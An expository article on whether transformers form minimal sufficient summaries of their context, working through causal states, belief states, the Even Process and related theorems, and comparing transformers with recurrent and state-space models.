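# Do transformers compress the past? Non-minimal sufficient statistics in models that keep the full context

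## What is a sufficient summary of the past?

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a stretch of text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for building them. A transformer keeps a record of every token in its context and can use all of it at each step. Recurrent networks and state-space models instead keep a summary of fixed size. The smallest summary that keeps everything useful for prediction has an exact mathematical definition. It is much less clear whether a transformer, which has the whole record available, forms anything like that summary.

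### Predicting a random process

The theory treats text as the output of a random process, which is a sequence of random variables X₁, X₂, X₃, … with values in a fixed vocabulary. The process assigns a definite probability to every finite string. The history at position t is the context up to and including that position, x₁ … xₜ. Next-token prediction means estimating P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ), the probability of each possible next token given the history.

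Training scores these estimates with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that gave the token a probability of 0.68 has a loss of 0.56 bits, and one that gave it 0.32 has a loss of 1.64 bits. The true conditional probabilities give the lowest possible average loss. Any other predictor's average loss exceeds this minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

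Most of what follows uses a small example from Chedid (2026), *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*. Someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it forever. The first coin lands A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2; the second has these probabilities reversed. An observer who does not know which coin was picked sees AAB. The first coin produces that string with probability 0.128 and the second with probability 0.032, so the observer should now assign probability 0.8 to the first coin. The probability that the next toss is A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

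The order of the tosses doesn't affect the prediction. Each A multiplies the odds on the first coin by four and each B divides them by four, so the number of As minus the number of Bs determines the odds and therefore the prediction. Twenty tosses can produce 1,048,576 sequences, but the difference can take only 21 values.

### Summaries as partitions

The count difference is a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning a function of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does. "The future" can mean the next token alone or everything that follows, and a statistic can be sufficient for the first but not the second. The count difference is sufficient for both, because every later toss depends only on the coin.

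A sufficient summary only has to separate histories that require different predictions, and need not contain enough information to reconstruct them. We can therefore think of it as a way of sorting histories. Any function of the history puts two histories in the same class when it gives them the same value. The classes form a partition, in which every history belongs to exactly one class. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) builds its whole theory on this picture. The form of the values doesn't matter, so a number, a vector and a paragraph of English are the same summary if they sort the histories in the same way.

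A summary fails when it merges histories with different distributions over futures, because a predictor that uses only the summary must make the same prediction for all of them. Chedid calculates the loss in a simple case, where a summary merges two equally likely contexts with next-token probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The best prediction from the summary is (0.5, 0.5), and the average excess loss is 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits. No later computation on the summary can reduce this loss. But a summary that separates two histories with the same distribution over futures predicts exactly as well as one that merges them.

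Many different summaries can therefore be sufficient at once. For the two coins, here are three, each with the class that contains AAB among histories of at most three tosses:

| Summary | Histories in the same class as AAB |
|---|---|
| The whole history | AAB |
| The number of As and the number of Bs | AAB, ABA, BAA |
| The number of As minus the number of Bs | A, AAB, ABA, BAA |

All three partitions predict equally well. The first refines the second, meaning that it splits the second's classes further and never mixes them, and the second likewise refines the third. The third cannot get any coarser without predicting less well. Merging a difference of 1 with a difference of 2, for instance, would combine histories after which A has a probability of 0.68 with histories after which it has a probability of 0.76. A sufficient statistic that allows no further merging is minimal. A summary that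 kept only the last token would be small but not sufficient, because it would group A with BBA, after which the probability of another A is only 0.32.

Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the size of a summary by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the current history's class. After three tosses of the unknown coin, the entropy of the whole history is 2.76 bits and that of the count difference is 2.00 bits. The other 0.76 bits come from the order of the tosses, which doesn't help predict later tosses.

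### Causal states and belief states

Two histories belong to the same causal state when every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after either one. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states are the unique minimal sufficient partition of histories. They also describe the states as the limit of a series of refinements. The first step groups histories with the same probabilities for the next token, and later steps split those groups wherever members differ over the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on. The entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity of the process. "Causal" here means only that pasts of one kind regularly precede futures of one kind, which can be established without any intervention.

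Shalizi and Crutchfield assume histories that stretch back without limit, but a language model's context window has a first token. In the coin example, an observer with an unlimited past would have worked out which coin is in play, so only two causal states would remain, whereas an observer who starts from the first toss needs one for each value of the count difference. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the additional states transient causal states, and a model that reads a text from its beginning has to deal with them.

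Belief states come at the same matter from the side of the source. Suppose that a hidden Markov model generates the tokens: a machine with a finite set of hidden states, which emits one token each time it moves from state to state. Each token x has its own transition matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. An observer who knows the machine but cannot see its state can still hold a probability for each state. The row vector η of these probabilities is the belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update on seeing x as

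η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. In words: multiply by the token's matrix, then divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one. The total is itself informative, being the probability that the observer gave to x just before it arrived.

The two coins make a hidden Markov model whose hidden state never changes. The belief starts at (0.5, 0.5). An A moves it to (0.8, 0.2), a second A to (0.94, 0.06), and a B brings it back to (0.8, 0.2). So AAB and A, which have the same count difference, lead to the same belief.

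Shai and colleagues use an example source whose hidden state changes over time. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each phase of the cycle. Two equal tokens in a row reveal the phase, because 11 can only be the fixed 1 followed by a random 1, and 00 can only be a random 0 followed by the fixed 0. From then on the observer is certain of the phase, and the belief cycles through three values.

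Few sources are this simple. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, stress that a hidden Markov model with a handful of hidden states generically leads an observer through infinitely many beliefs, often arranged in a fractal. Statistical complexity can then be infinite, so a minimal summary, the smallest one that loses nothing, may still be very large.

A belief state is always sufficient, because the probabilities of the hidden states determine the probabilities of everything the machine will emit. The partition of histories by belief is therefore either the causal-state partition or a refinement of it. The two coincide when different beliefs always give different probabilities for future output. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) states this condition as the absence of redundancy in the description of the source. The condition fails for a machine with two hidden states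 given by Jurgens and Crutchfield. Its beliefs form a Cantor set, which is uncountable, but they all assign the same probabilities to the next symbol. The machine's output is statistically identical to flips of a fair coin, so it has a single causal state, and tracking the belief does not improve an observer's predictions.

Jurgens and Crutchfield regard such cases as rare and offer a check. If every belief gives a different distribution for the next symbol, the beliefs are the causal states. A source can fail this check and still have no redundant beliefs, since two beliefs can give the same distribution for the next symbol but different distributions for later ones.

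Terms vary in meaning between papers, and "belief state" varies the most. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) applies it to any sufficient statistic of the history for the future tokens, so the complete, uncompressed history also counts as a belief state. Below, the term means the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, unless otherwise noted.

### How three architectures carry the past

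The count difference and the belief state can each be updated using only the current value and the new token. The count difference, for example, goes up by one for an A and down by one for a B. This kind of rule is called a recursive update, and a model that uses one can discard the earlier tokens.

Recurrent networks have this form by construction. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, write it as sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), with an output computed from sₜ and xₜ, where the size of s does not grow with t. In a classic recurrent network, s is a single vector and F is a learned nonlinear function. Past tokens can affect later outputs only through this state. If a detail of token 12 is missing from the state at position 13, the network cannot recover it later.

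A state-space model is also recurrent in this sense, with a state that is usually a matrix and an update that is mostly linear. *ReplaySSM* (2026) gives the rule for one layer of Mamba-2, a well-known model of the type, as

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

The layer shrinks the old state by a factor αₜ between 0 and 1, then adds the product of two vectors computed from the current input, a value vₜ and a key kₜ. It reads the state by multiplying Sₜ by a third vector, the query. The new state is a linear function of the old one, but the input sets αₜ, so the amount of forgetting can vary from token to token. Gated DeltaNet, a related design, first removes part of what the state holds under the new key, then writes the new value there. These refinements give a model more control over what it keeps, but they do not enlarge the state. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* points out that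 the state is the model's only access to its context.

A transformer, by contrast, starts at each position with a vector that represents the current token, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized the name "residual stream" for this running total. Most of the computation stays within one position, but attention brings in information from earlier positions. Each layer computes a key and a value at every position. It also computes a query at the current position, compares it with all the keys so far, and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight of position i as proportional to exp(qₜ·kᵢ), where qₜ is the current query and kᵢ is the key at position i.

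Keys and values do not change once computed, so during inference the model stores them in the key-value cache, which gains an entry in every layer with each new token. The residual stream starts afresh at each position. Position t+1 begins with its own token and builds what it needs from the cache, rather than inheriting the finished vector from position t. The vector at each position still depends only on the tokens up to that position, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. It is therefore a function of the history, so we can ask whether it is sufficient and which histories it merges.

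In the coin example, a transformer doesn't need to carry a summary forward from one toss to the next. At any position, it could compute the count difference from scratch by giving equal weight to every toss so far, averaging +1 for each A and −1 for each B, and multiplying the average by the number of tosses. The cache would still hold a separate entry for every toss.

The designs differ most visibly in storage. *Expanding Attention* (2026) compares a small key-value cache with the fixed state of a recurrent approximation to attention. The cache takes 0.6 MB at 4,096 tokens, 5.0 MB at 32,768 and 20.0 MB at 131,072. The fixed state takes 2.5 MB at every length in the six-term version, so below roughly 16,000 tokens the "compressed" state is larger than the cache. The fixed size becomes a constraint only when the history contains more information than the state can hold.

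Goomba Lab stretches the word "state" to cover all three designs by treating the cache as the transformer's state. Park and Yang observe that a transformer fits their recurrent equation only if s is the whole growing cache. Each update then appends an entry and discards nothing. Unlike a recurrent network or a state-space model, a transformer doesn't have to fit an ever-longer past into a fixed space, and log loss doesn't penalize it for keeping distinctions it doesn't use. What, if anything, would make it discard them?

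## What do the uniqueness theorems prove, and what do they leave free?

A model can predict perfectly without discarding any of the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that an observer can compute the causal states from any optimal summary of the past. If the summary must also be as small as possible, the causal states are the only solution. Without that requirement, it may keep any other information about the past as well.

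A source called the Even Process illustrates this. It has two hidden states. In state A it emits 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. A 0 leaves it in A, and a 1 takes it to B, where it always emits another 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length, as in 0110 or 011110, and the string 010 never occurs. An observer who has seen a 0 can find the state by counting the 1s since then. An even count (including zero) means A, and an odd count means B.

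Only the parity of the count matters, but no fixed window of recent tokens is guaranteed to reveal it, because a run of 1s can fill the window. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) points out that no finite-order Markov chain can represent the process.

### Every optimal summary refines the causal states

Let C be the causal state, R the class of the current history under some other summary, and F the next L tokens. The conditional entropy H[F|R] is the average uncertainty about F, in bits, that remains for an observer who knows R. Shalizi and Crutchfield's first theorem is that, for every R and every L,

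H[F|R] ≥ H[F|C] = H[F|whole history].

The inequality holds because R is a function of the history, and no function of the history can contain more information about the future than the history does. The equality follows from the definition of a causal state, because all histories in the same state give the same forecast.

Their next result, the refinement lemma, shows that any other summary that reaches this minimum for every L must refine the causal states. The proof uses the concavity of entropy, which means that a mixture of distributions has at least the average entropy of its components, and strictly more if the components differ.

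1. Suppose that one class of R contains histories from two causal states, both with positive probability.
2. The forecast from that class is a mixture of two distributions over futures. Because the causal states are different, these distributions differ at some length L.
3. By concavity, an observer who knows only the class is more uncertain about the next L tokens, on average, than one who also knows the causal state.
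4. The other classes cannot make up for this, since mixing never reduces uncertainty below the average. So H[F|R] is greater than H[F|C], and R is not optimal.

The Even Process shows the size of the penalty. The source moves from A to B half the time and always returns from B to A, so it spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. A summary that ignored parity would always predict a 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty per token. An observer who knows the state has 1 bit of uncertainty in A and none in B, or 0.667 bits on average. Merging the two states therefore adds 0.252 bits of uncertainty per token.

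Shalizi and Crutchfield note that the proof does not work in the other direction, because splitting a causal state in two leaves the forecast unchanged.

### The smallest one is unique

Since each class of an optimal summary lies inside a single causal state, the class determines the causal state. There is thus a function g with C = g(R), and the entropy of R splits into two parts:

H[R] = H[C] + H[R|C].

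The first part is the statistical complexity, which depends only on the process. The second is the average number of bits R uses for distinctions within causal states. The second part cannot be negative, which proves the minimality theorem that no optimal summary has lower entropy than the causal states.

The uniqueness theorem adds the condition that the rival has the same entropy as the causal states. H[R|C] is then zero, so the causal state also determines R, and the two summaries are the same up to relabelling. For a rival with higher entropy, only the refinement lemma applies, and it puts no upper limit on H[R|C].

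Shalizi and Crutchfield make this point when they explain why they need minimality. Without it, they write, "we could trivially elaborate internal states" while the observed process stayed the same. The apparent memory of the process would then grow without bound and would no longer be a property of the process. They wanted to define a measure of complexity, not to predict which summary a learning system would arrive at.

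Crutchfield and Shalizi give an example of such elaboration in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*. Three hidden states form a ring. At each step the machine either stays where it is and emits 0, or moves to the next state and emits 1, with equal probability. The output is a series of fair coin flips, so there is one causal state and the statistical complexity is zero. An observer who knew the starting point could still follow the machine around the ring by counting 1s modulo 3. That summary holds 1.58 bits in the long run and predicts exactly as well as no summary at all. The equivalent summary for a ring of 1,024 states would hold 10 bits and predict no better. Crutchfield and Shalizi add further states to get what they call "Rube Goldberg" automata, which have ever more internal structure but the same output.

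A similar result holds for finite automata, the machines that recognize regular languages. Each regular language has one smallest deterministic automaton and any number of larger ones that accept the same strings. In *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) compare the construction of causal states to the standard method for finding the smallest automaton, and note that their theorems are not restricted to finite-state machines.

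### Three optimal summaries of the Even Process

Suppose an observer starts watching the Even Process at an arbitrary moment and sees 1,000 tokens. The causal state, the length of the current run of 1s and the full history all give the same predictions, but they differ greatly in size.

The causal state is A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, so its entropy is (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

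The run of 1s since the last 0 has length 0 when the last token was a 0, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Lengths 1 and 2 have probability 1/6 each, lengths 3 and 4 have probability 1/12 each, and so on. The parity of the length accounts for 0.918 bits of its entropy. Among the even lengths, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which gives an entropy of exactly 2 bits. The odd lengths follow the same pattern, so the total is 2.918 bits.

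**The full history.** The state before the first token has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Given the current state, the next token adds 2/3 of a bit on average, and the state and token together determine the next state. The starting state and the 1,000 tokens therefore have a joint entropy of 0.918 + 1,000 × 2/3, or 667.6 bits. The tokens alone have almost the same entropy, about 668 bits, because the starting state can be worked out from the number of 1s before the first 0. This fails only if all 1,000 tokens are 1s, which has probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

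| Summary | Entropy in bits | Bits beyond the causal state | Average loss per token in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal state | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Run of 1s since the last 0 | 2.918 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Full history of 1,000 tokens | about 668 | about 667 | 0.667 |

The three summaries give the same predictions for every individual history that contains a 0, not just on average. If the history ends in 01111, the run length is 4, the state is A, and all three give a probability of 1/2 that the next token is 1. One more 1 makes the run length 5 and the state B, and all three then give a probability of 1 that the next token is 1. Their predictions for later tokens also match, because the current state fixes the probabilities of all future strings.

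The gap widens as the text gets longer, because the history gains 2/3 of a bit of entropy per token while the entropies of the causal state and the run length stay constant. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes this pattern for many processes, where the entropy of a block of tokens approaches a straight line as the block gets longer. The slope of that line is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about each new token.

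A minimal summary can hold more information than the past shares with the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that this shared information, the excess entropy, is at most the statistical complexity. The two are equal for the Even Process, because the number of 1s still to come before the next 0 reveals the current parity. They differ for the Golden Mean Process, another of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples. That source never emits two 0s in a row, and after a 1 it emits either token with probability 1/2. Its causal state is the last token, which holds 0.918 bits, but the past and the future share only 0.252 bits. An optimal predictor cannot drop the remainder, because it needs to know whether the last token was a 0 or a 1 to predict the next one. An optimal summary's size should therefore be compared with the statistical complexity rather than the excess entropy.

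### Transitions between causal states are the least random

Shalizi and Crutchfield's last optimality theorem concerns how a summary changes over time. A causal state and the next token together determine the next causal state, because two histories with the same distribution over futures still have matching distributions after the same token is added to both. Causal states can therefore always be updated recursively, but an optimal rival need not have a recursive update.

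Let X be the next token, and let C′ and R′ be the next values of C and R. The theorem is that H[R′|R] is at least H[C′|C], so an observer is never less uncertain about a rival's next class than about the next causal state. The proof amounts to writing the difference as

H[R′|R] − H[C′|C] = H[R′|R, X] + (H[X|C, C′] − H[X|R, R′]).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the rival's next class that remains after the token arrives. It is zero if the rival has a recursive update. The term in brackets measures how much more the rival's transitions reveal about the token than the transitions between causal states do. This difference cannot be negative, because the rival's classes determine the causal states.

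In the ring of three states, the term in brackets is 1 bit. The single causal state never changes, whereas each step of the ring records whether the token was a 0 or a 1.

For the Even Process, however, the theorem does not distinguish between the three summaries in the table. From A, a 0 and a 1 lead to different causal states, and from B only one token is possible, so the transitions between causal states already determine every token. The run length updates recursively, going up by one after a 1 and back to zero after a 0, and so does the growing history, which adds each new token to the end. The transition uncertainty is 2/3 of a bit in all three cases, so the causal states are not the only summary with minimal randomness.

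One summary with more random transitions pairs the parity of the current run with the token five positions back. This pair is sufficient because it contains the parity, but it cannot be updated recursively. The next pair includes the token that is now four positions back, which the current pair does not record. A recurrent network would have to store more to maintain this pair, but a transformer could recompute it at each position.

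### A map to the causal states always exists

Even when a summary is not minimal, the function g still maps it to the causal state, as long as the summary is sufficient for the whole future. In statistics, a minimal sufficient statistic is defined as one that is a function of every other sufficient statistic, and Shalizi and Crutchfield use this property to show that the causal states qualify. The causal state usually does not determine the summary. For example, if we know only the parity of a run of 1s, we can't tell whether its length is 3 or 33.

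The theorems don't require g to be simple. To get the causal state from the run length, g has to separate even numbers from odd ones. If a network stored the run length as a single number, no linear function with a threshold could do that, because even and odd values alternate along the number line. If the network gave each length up to some maximum its own coordinate, a linear function could do it by adding up the coordinates for the even lengths. Both encodings partition histories in the same way, but the causal state is much easier to compute from the second.

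From the full history, g must find the last 0 and compute the parity of the number of symbols after it. An encrypted copy of the history would also be sufficient, because encryption with a fixed key maps different histories to different ciphertexts, but g would then also have to decrypt it. Because g exists even when the full history is kept, recovering the causal states from a network's activations does not show that the network discarded anything.

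The theorems prove that the minimal summary is unique only up to relabelling, so they also leave its form open. Hong (2026) describes the linear case in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*. Transforming a model's final vector by an invertible matrix, and the output layer by the inverse to match, leaves every token probability unchanged. The theorems identify which histories an optimal minimal summary may merge, but not where it places the resulting classes in a vector space.

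### What the theorems assume

Shalizi and Crutchfield's results apply to predictors of the whole future. A summary that only has to predict the next token can sometimes be coarser than the causal states. For example, a source might emit blocks of three tokens, each made up of a random A or B, a dash, and the same letter again. The token after the first letter is always a dash, so a summary that is sufficient for the next token can merge the A and B cases there. A summary that is sufficient for the whole future has to keep them separate, because the first letter determines the one after the dash.

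A model that has to compute each summary from only the previous summary and the new token must carry the letter past the dash. More generally, if a summary can be updated recursively in this way and is sufficient for the next token at every position, it is sufficient for the whole future. This is because the current summary gives the probabilities of the next token, the summary and that token give the next summary, and the process repeats. A transformer does not have to compute its summaries recursively.

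A vector that is sufficient for the next token can also contain extra content. Hong constructs a predictor whose internal vector has one part that is sufficient for the next token and another that follows a random walk and has no effect on the output. The predictor still achieves the lowest possible loss, since log loss depends only on the output probabilities.

The theorems hold "almost everywhere", so a rival statistic can group some histories in any way if their total probability is zero. Some infinite pasts have probability zero even though the process's rules allow them. In the Even Process, for example, an infinite past of all 1s is allowed but has probability zero, and it does not reveal the state. For finite contexts over a finite vocabulary, the only histories with probability zero are those that the source never produces. In the Even Process, these include every string that contains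 010. Two perfect predictors can therefore give completely different continuations of 010, and two minimal ones can assign it to different states.

The assumption of an infinite past leaves out the period in which an observer does not yet know the state. Someone who joins the Even Process at an unknown moment starts with a belief of (2/3, 1/3) for A and B. A first 1 changes it to (1/2, 1/2), a second 1 changes it back, and the belief keeps alternating until a 0 reveals the state. These two beliefs give different predictions, so a reader who starts from the first token needs four causal states, of which two are transient. The transient states soon become rare, since the chance that no 0 has appeared is 1 in 1,024 after 20 tokens, but that chance never reaches zero. Accordingly, *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) finds that the average uncertainty about the state of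 the Even Process vanishes only in the limit of long histories. The concavity argument also works for finite histories, as long as the transient states count as causal states.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change with time. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that a given history has the same distribution over futures whenever it occurs. Under this condition, the entropy of the causal states can vary with time.

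Comparing entropies also requires them to be finite, which rules out the sources with infinite statistical complexity that Jurgens and Crutchfield describe. Adding the last hundred tokens to the causal state of such a source would give another summary with infinite entropy, so the equal-entropy condition would no longer distinguish that summary from the causal state alone. The map g would still exist, because the proof of its existence compares only the uncertainty about the next L tokens, which is finite.

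Finally, the theorems are about exactly optimal prediction, which a trained model only approximates. Suppose a summary of the Even Process tracks the length of the current run of 1s up to 40 and puts all longer runs in one class. That class mixes the two causal states, so the summary is not sufficient and the refinement lemma does not apply to it. But runs longer than 40 have a total probability of about 6 in 10 million, and merging them raises the average loss by only 0.0000002 bits per token. A model with nearly optimal loss may therefore merge histories that an optimal predictor would keep separate, if those histories are rare enough. Shalizi and Crutchfield leave open what the best summary looks like at each level of accuracy below the optimum.

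## Where in a transformer could a compressed summary be?

The theorems compare summaries of the past, but a transformer contains several objects that could count as its summary, and perfect prediction requires different information in each. The key-value cache may preserve the text word for word, while the vector that produces the next prediction holds less than the causal state.

### The cache, the middle layers and the final vector

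The cache is the closest counterpart to a recurrent state. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) describes a recurrent layer as a function that outputs an updated vector for the current token, which goes to the next layer, and a hidden state, which goes to the next token. Recurrent networks often use one vector for both, but the definition allows two different ones. In a transformer, the residual stream carries the updated vector to the next layer, while the cache makes the keys and values available to later tokens.

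From position t+1 on, the first t tokens can affect the model's predictions only through their cached keys and values. If all those predictions are perfect, the cache and the prediction made at position t together determine the probability of every continuation. By the refinement lemma, two histories from different causal states must then differ in the cache or in that prediction. Histories from the same causal state can easily differ there too. Each first-layer key and value depends only on one token and its position, so if different tokens get different keys or values, anyone could recover the text from the cache.

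Higher layers at position t turn the middle-layer vector there into a prediction, and later positions attend to the keys and values computed from it. Neither use requires the vector to summarize the whole past, because the higher layers and the later positions can still attend to earlier tokens directly, and token t is the only input that has to come from position t.

The vector that leaves the last layer goes only to the output layer, which converts it into next-token probabilities. No later position reads it, because each layer makes its keys and values from the vector that enters that layer. When the model writes text, only the chosen token passes from the output layer to the next position.

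Trained models show something like this division of labour. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) replaced the vectors of all previous tokens at one layer with random vectors of the same length, then ran the higher layers as normal. On the capitals dataset, this did little harm when the replacement was made at about layer 20 to 25 or later. Freezing the earlier tokens' vectors did little harm from about layer 15, roughly halfway up. By then the last position had evidently collected most of the necessary information, although a task with more steps might use the higher layers more.

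*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) measured how well a linear probe, a linear model trained on a network's internal vectors, could recover the previous token at each layer. In an ordinary transformer, the probe's loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, the last layer. The paper also tested models with one stack of layers for the state and another for the prediction. In one of these, the previous-token loss was 2.03 at the top of the state stack, but in the prediction stack it rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12. Across the separated models, next-token probes at the top of the state stack had a loss of 4.8 to 5.4 nats, close to the 5.24 of a bigram model, which looks only at the current token. On the prediction stack, their loss was 3.5 to 3.7. A higher probe loss shows that information has become harder to read linearly, but it doesn't show that the information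 is gone.

Middle layers also contain some information about tokens beyond the next one. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used single vectors from GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, to predict the model's output at later positions. Their accuracy was above 48% at some layers.

### Enough for the next token but not for the rest

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that the final vector of a perfect next-token predictor need not be sufficient for the whole future. Their Theorem 3 is about belief states, by which they mean any vector from which one can sample the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities.

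Like the source that repeats a letter after a dash, the one in the proof repeats its first letter after a fixed token. It produces only two sequences, ACA and BCB, with probability 1/2 each. An encoder turns each history into a pair of numbers, and an output layer turns the pair into a prediction:

| History | Final vector | Prediction for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | A or B, with probability 1/2 each |
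| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

The loss is 1 bit on the first token and zero on the others, which is the lowest possible. But the vector is the same after A and after B, even though the sequence continues with CA in one case and CB in the other, so the continuation can't be predicted from that vector alone.

The encoder still gets the last token right because it computes each vector from the whole history. To distinguish AC from BC, it attends to the first token again.

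If the encoder is a transformer, its final vector after one token is coarser than the causal states, because it is the same for A and B, which belong to different causal states. After three tokens, the cache can be finer than the causal states. ACA and BCB belong to the same causal state because nothing remains to be predicted, but the cache can still differ between them.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it, because an encoder with different vectors for A and B would have the same loss. Hu and colleagues also probed trained models on a path-finding task, where the model must choose between two paths from a starting point. The vectors of a standard transformer lacked some of the information about later tokens. But that model had failed to learn the task and picked one of the two paths at random, so it is not an example of a perfect predictor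 with an insufficient vector.

A model that predicts several tokens ahead can still lose information about the future if it predicts each token separately. Theorem 4 uses the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, all equally likely. The two letters after D always match, and the two after S always differ. But in both cases the second token is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A model can therefore give the correct probabilities for each position while representing D and S the same way, which loses the information about whether the next two letters match.

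Next-token predictions also overlap in the source that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in turn, which Shai and colleagues call the Zero-One-Random process. An observer who joins at an unknown point can pass through seven different beliefs, which give only five different next-token distributions. Three of the beliefs give even odds:

| Tokens seen | Probability that the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit is next | Probability of a 0 next | Probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 next |
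|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 |

A final vector that only has to predict the next token could be identical in all three cases, but the predictions have to differ one token later. If the next token is 0, the probability that another 0 follows is 1/3 for the observer who had seen nothing, zero for the one who had seen 10, and 1 for the one who had seen 01.

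In this process, the overlap occurs only at the start. After three tokens the observer always knows the phase, and the three phases give a 0 with probability 1, 0 and 1/2 respectively, so from then on the next-token distribution identifies the causal state. In the Random-Random-XOR process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match, the overlap never goes away.

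A recurrent network has to preserve such distinctions because it updates its state recursively. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and hypothesize that the layers at each position must together hold everything relevant to the whole future.

A transformer can predict perfectly without representing information about the past at positions where the next token doesn't depend on it. Suppose Hu and colleagues' two sequences were ACCA and BCCB. At the first C, the next token is C in both. A transformer could leave the first letter out of every layer at that position and fetch it from the cache at the second C, where the letter determines the next token. If a trained transformer does represent the letter at the first C, the minimum of the loss alone doesn't explain why.

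### Recomputing the state at every position

The Even Process shows how a transformer can follow a hidden state without carrying it forward. Its state depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (A) or odd (B), and this number is also the distance from the latest 0 to the current position. One attention head and one feedforward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately, are enough to find its parity:

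1. The vector at each position starts with the token and an encoding of the position, including whether its number is odd or even.
2. The head gives position i a score of 10i, plus 10,000 if the token there is a 0. In a context of up to 1,000 tokens, the latest 0 then outscores every other position by at least 10, which gives it more than 99.99% of the attention weight.
3. The head copies the token and the parity of that position to the current one.
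4. The feedforward layer compares the two parities. If they match, the state is A, and if they differ, it is B.
5. The output layer gives a 1 a probability of 1/2 in state A and 1 in state B.

In the history 110111, for example, the latest 0 is at position 3 and the current position is 6. The parities differ, so the state is B and the next token must be a 1. When that 1 arrives, the head searches again from position 7 and finds the same 0. Both positions are odd, so the state is A. If no 0 has appeared yet, the head copies a 1. The feedforward layer can then use the beliefs of an observer who doesn't know the state, which also depend only on whether the position is odd or even.

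Position 7 does not use the state that position 6 computed. It can recalculate the state from the entire past, which *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) describes as a key difference between transformers and recurrent networks. Even if the final vector contained only the causal state, the cache would still hold every token.

A transformer could instead carry the state forward, but its layout limits how many times it can update it. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that information only flows upward through the layers. A position can combine the previous state with a new token only in a layer above the one where the previous position finished computing that state. Each update moves the state up at least one layer, so a model with 32 layers could make at most 32 updates.

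Lower layers at later positions also can't read a summary stored in a high layer. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who packs his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". If the model identifies this as a river bank only in the sixth layer, the first five layers at every later token can't use that conclusion. Recomputation avoids the problem when a few layers can compute the current state directly from all the tokens, as they can for the Even Process.

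### How trained transformers find the state

An automaton computes its state one token at a time. A transformer could imitate it with one layer per token, but it doesn't need that many. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence, and proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length.

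The construction treats each token as a function from old states to new ones. The layers combine these functions for pairs of neighbouring tokens, then for groups of four, then eight, and so on. Many automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't grow with length. One layer is enough to compute the parity of a string of bits, because attention adds up the 1s and the feedforward network works out whether the total is odd or even.

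To see whether training finds shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata and sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. The training targets were the correct states at every position, which next-token prediction doesn't provide. But accuracy was at least 99.6% on five tasks where the targets revealed only part of the state, such as whether a count was divisible by four.

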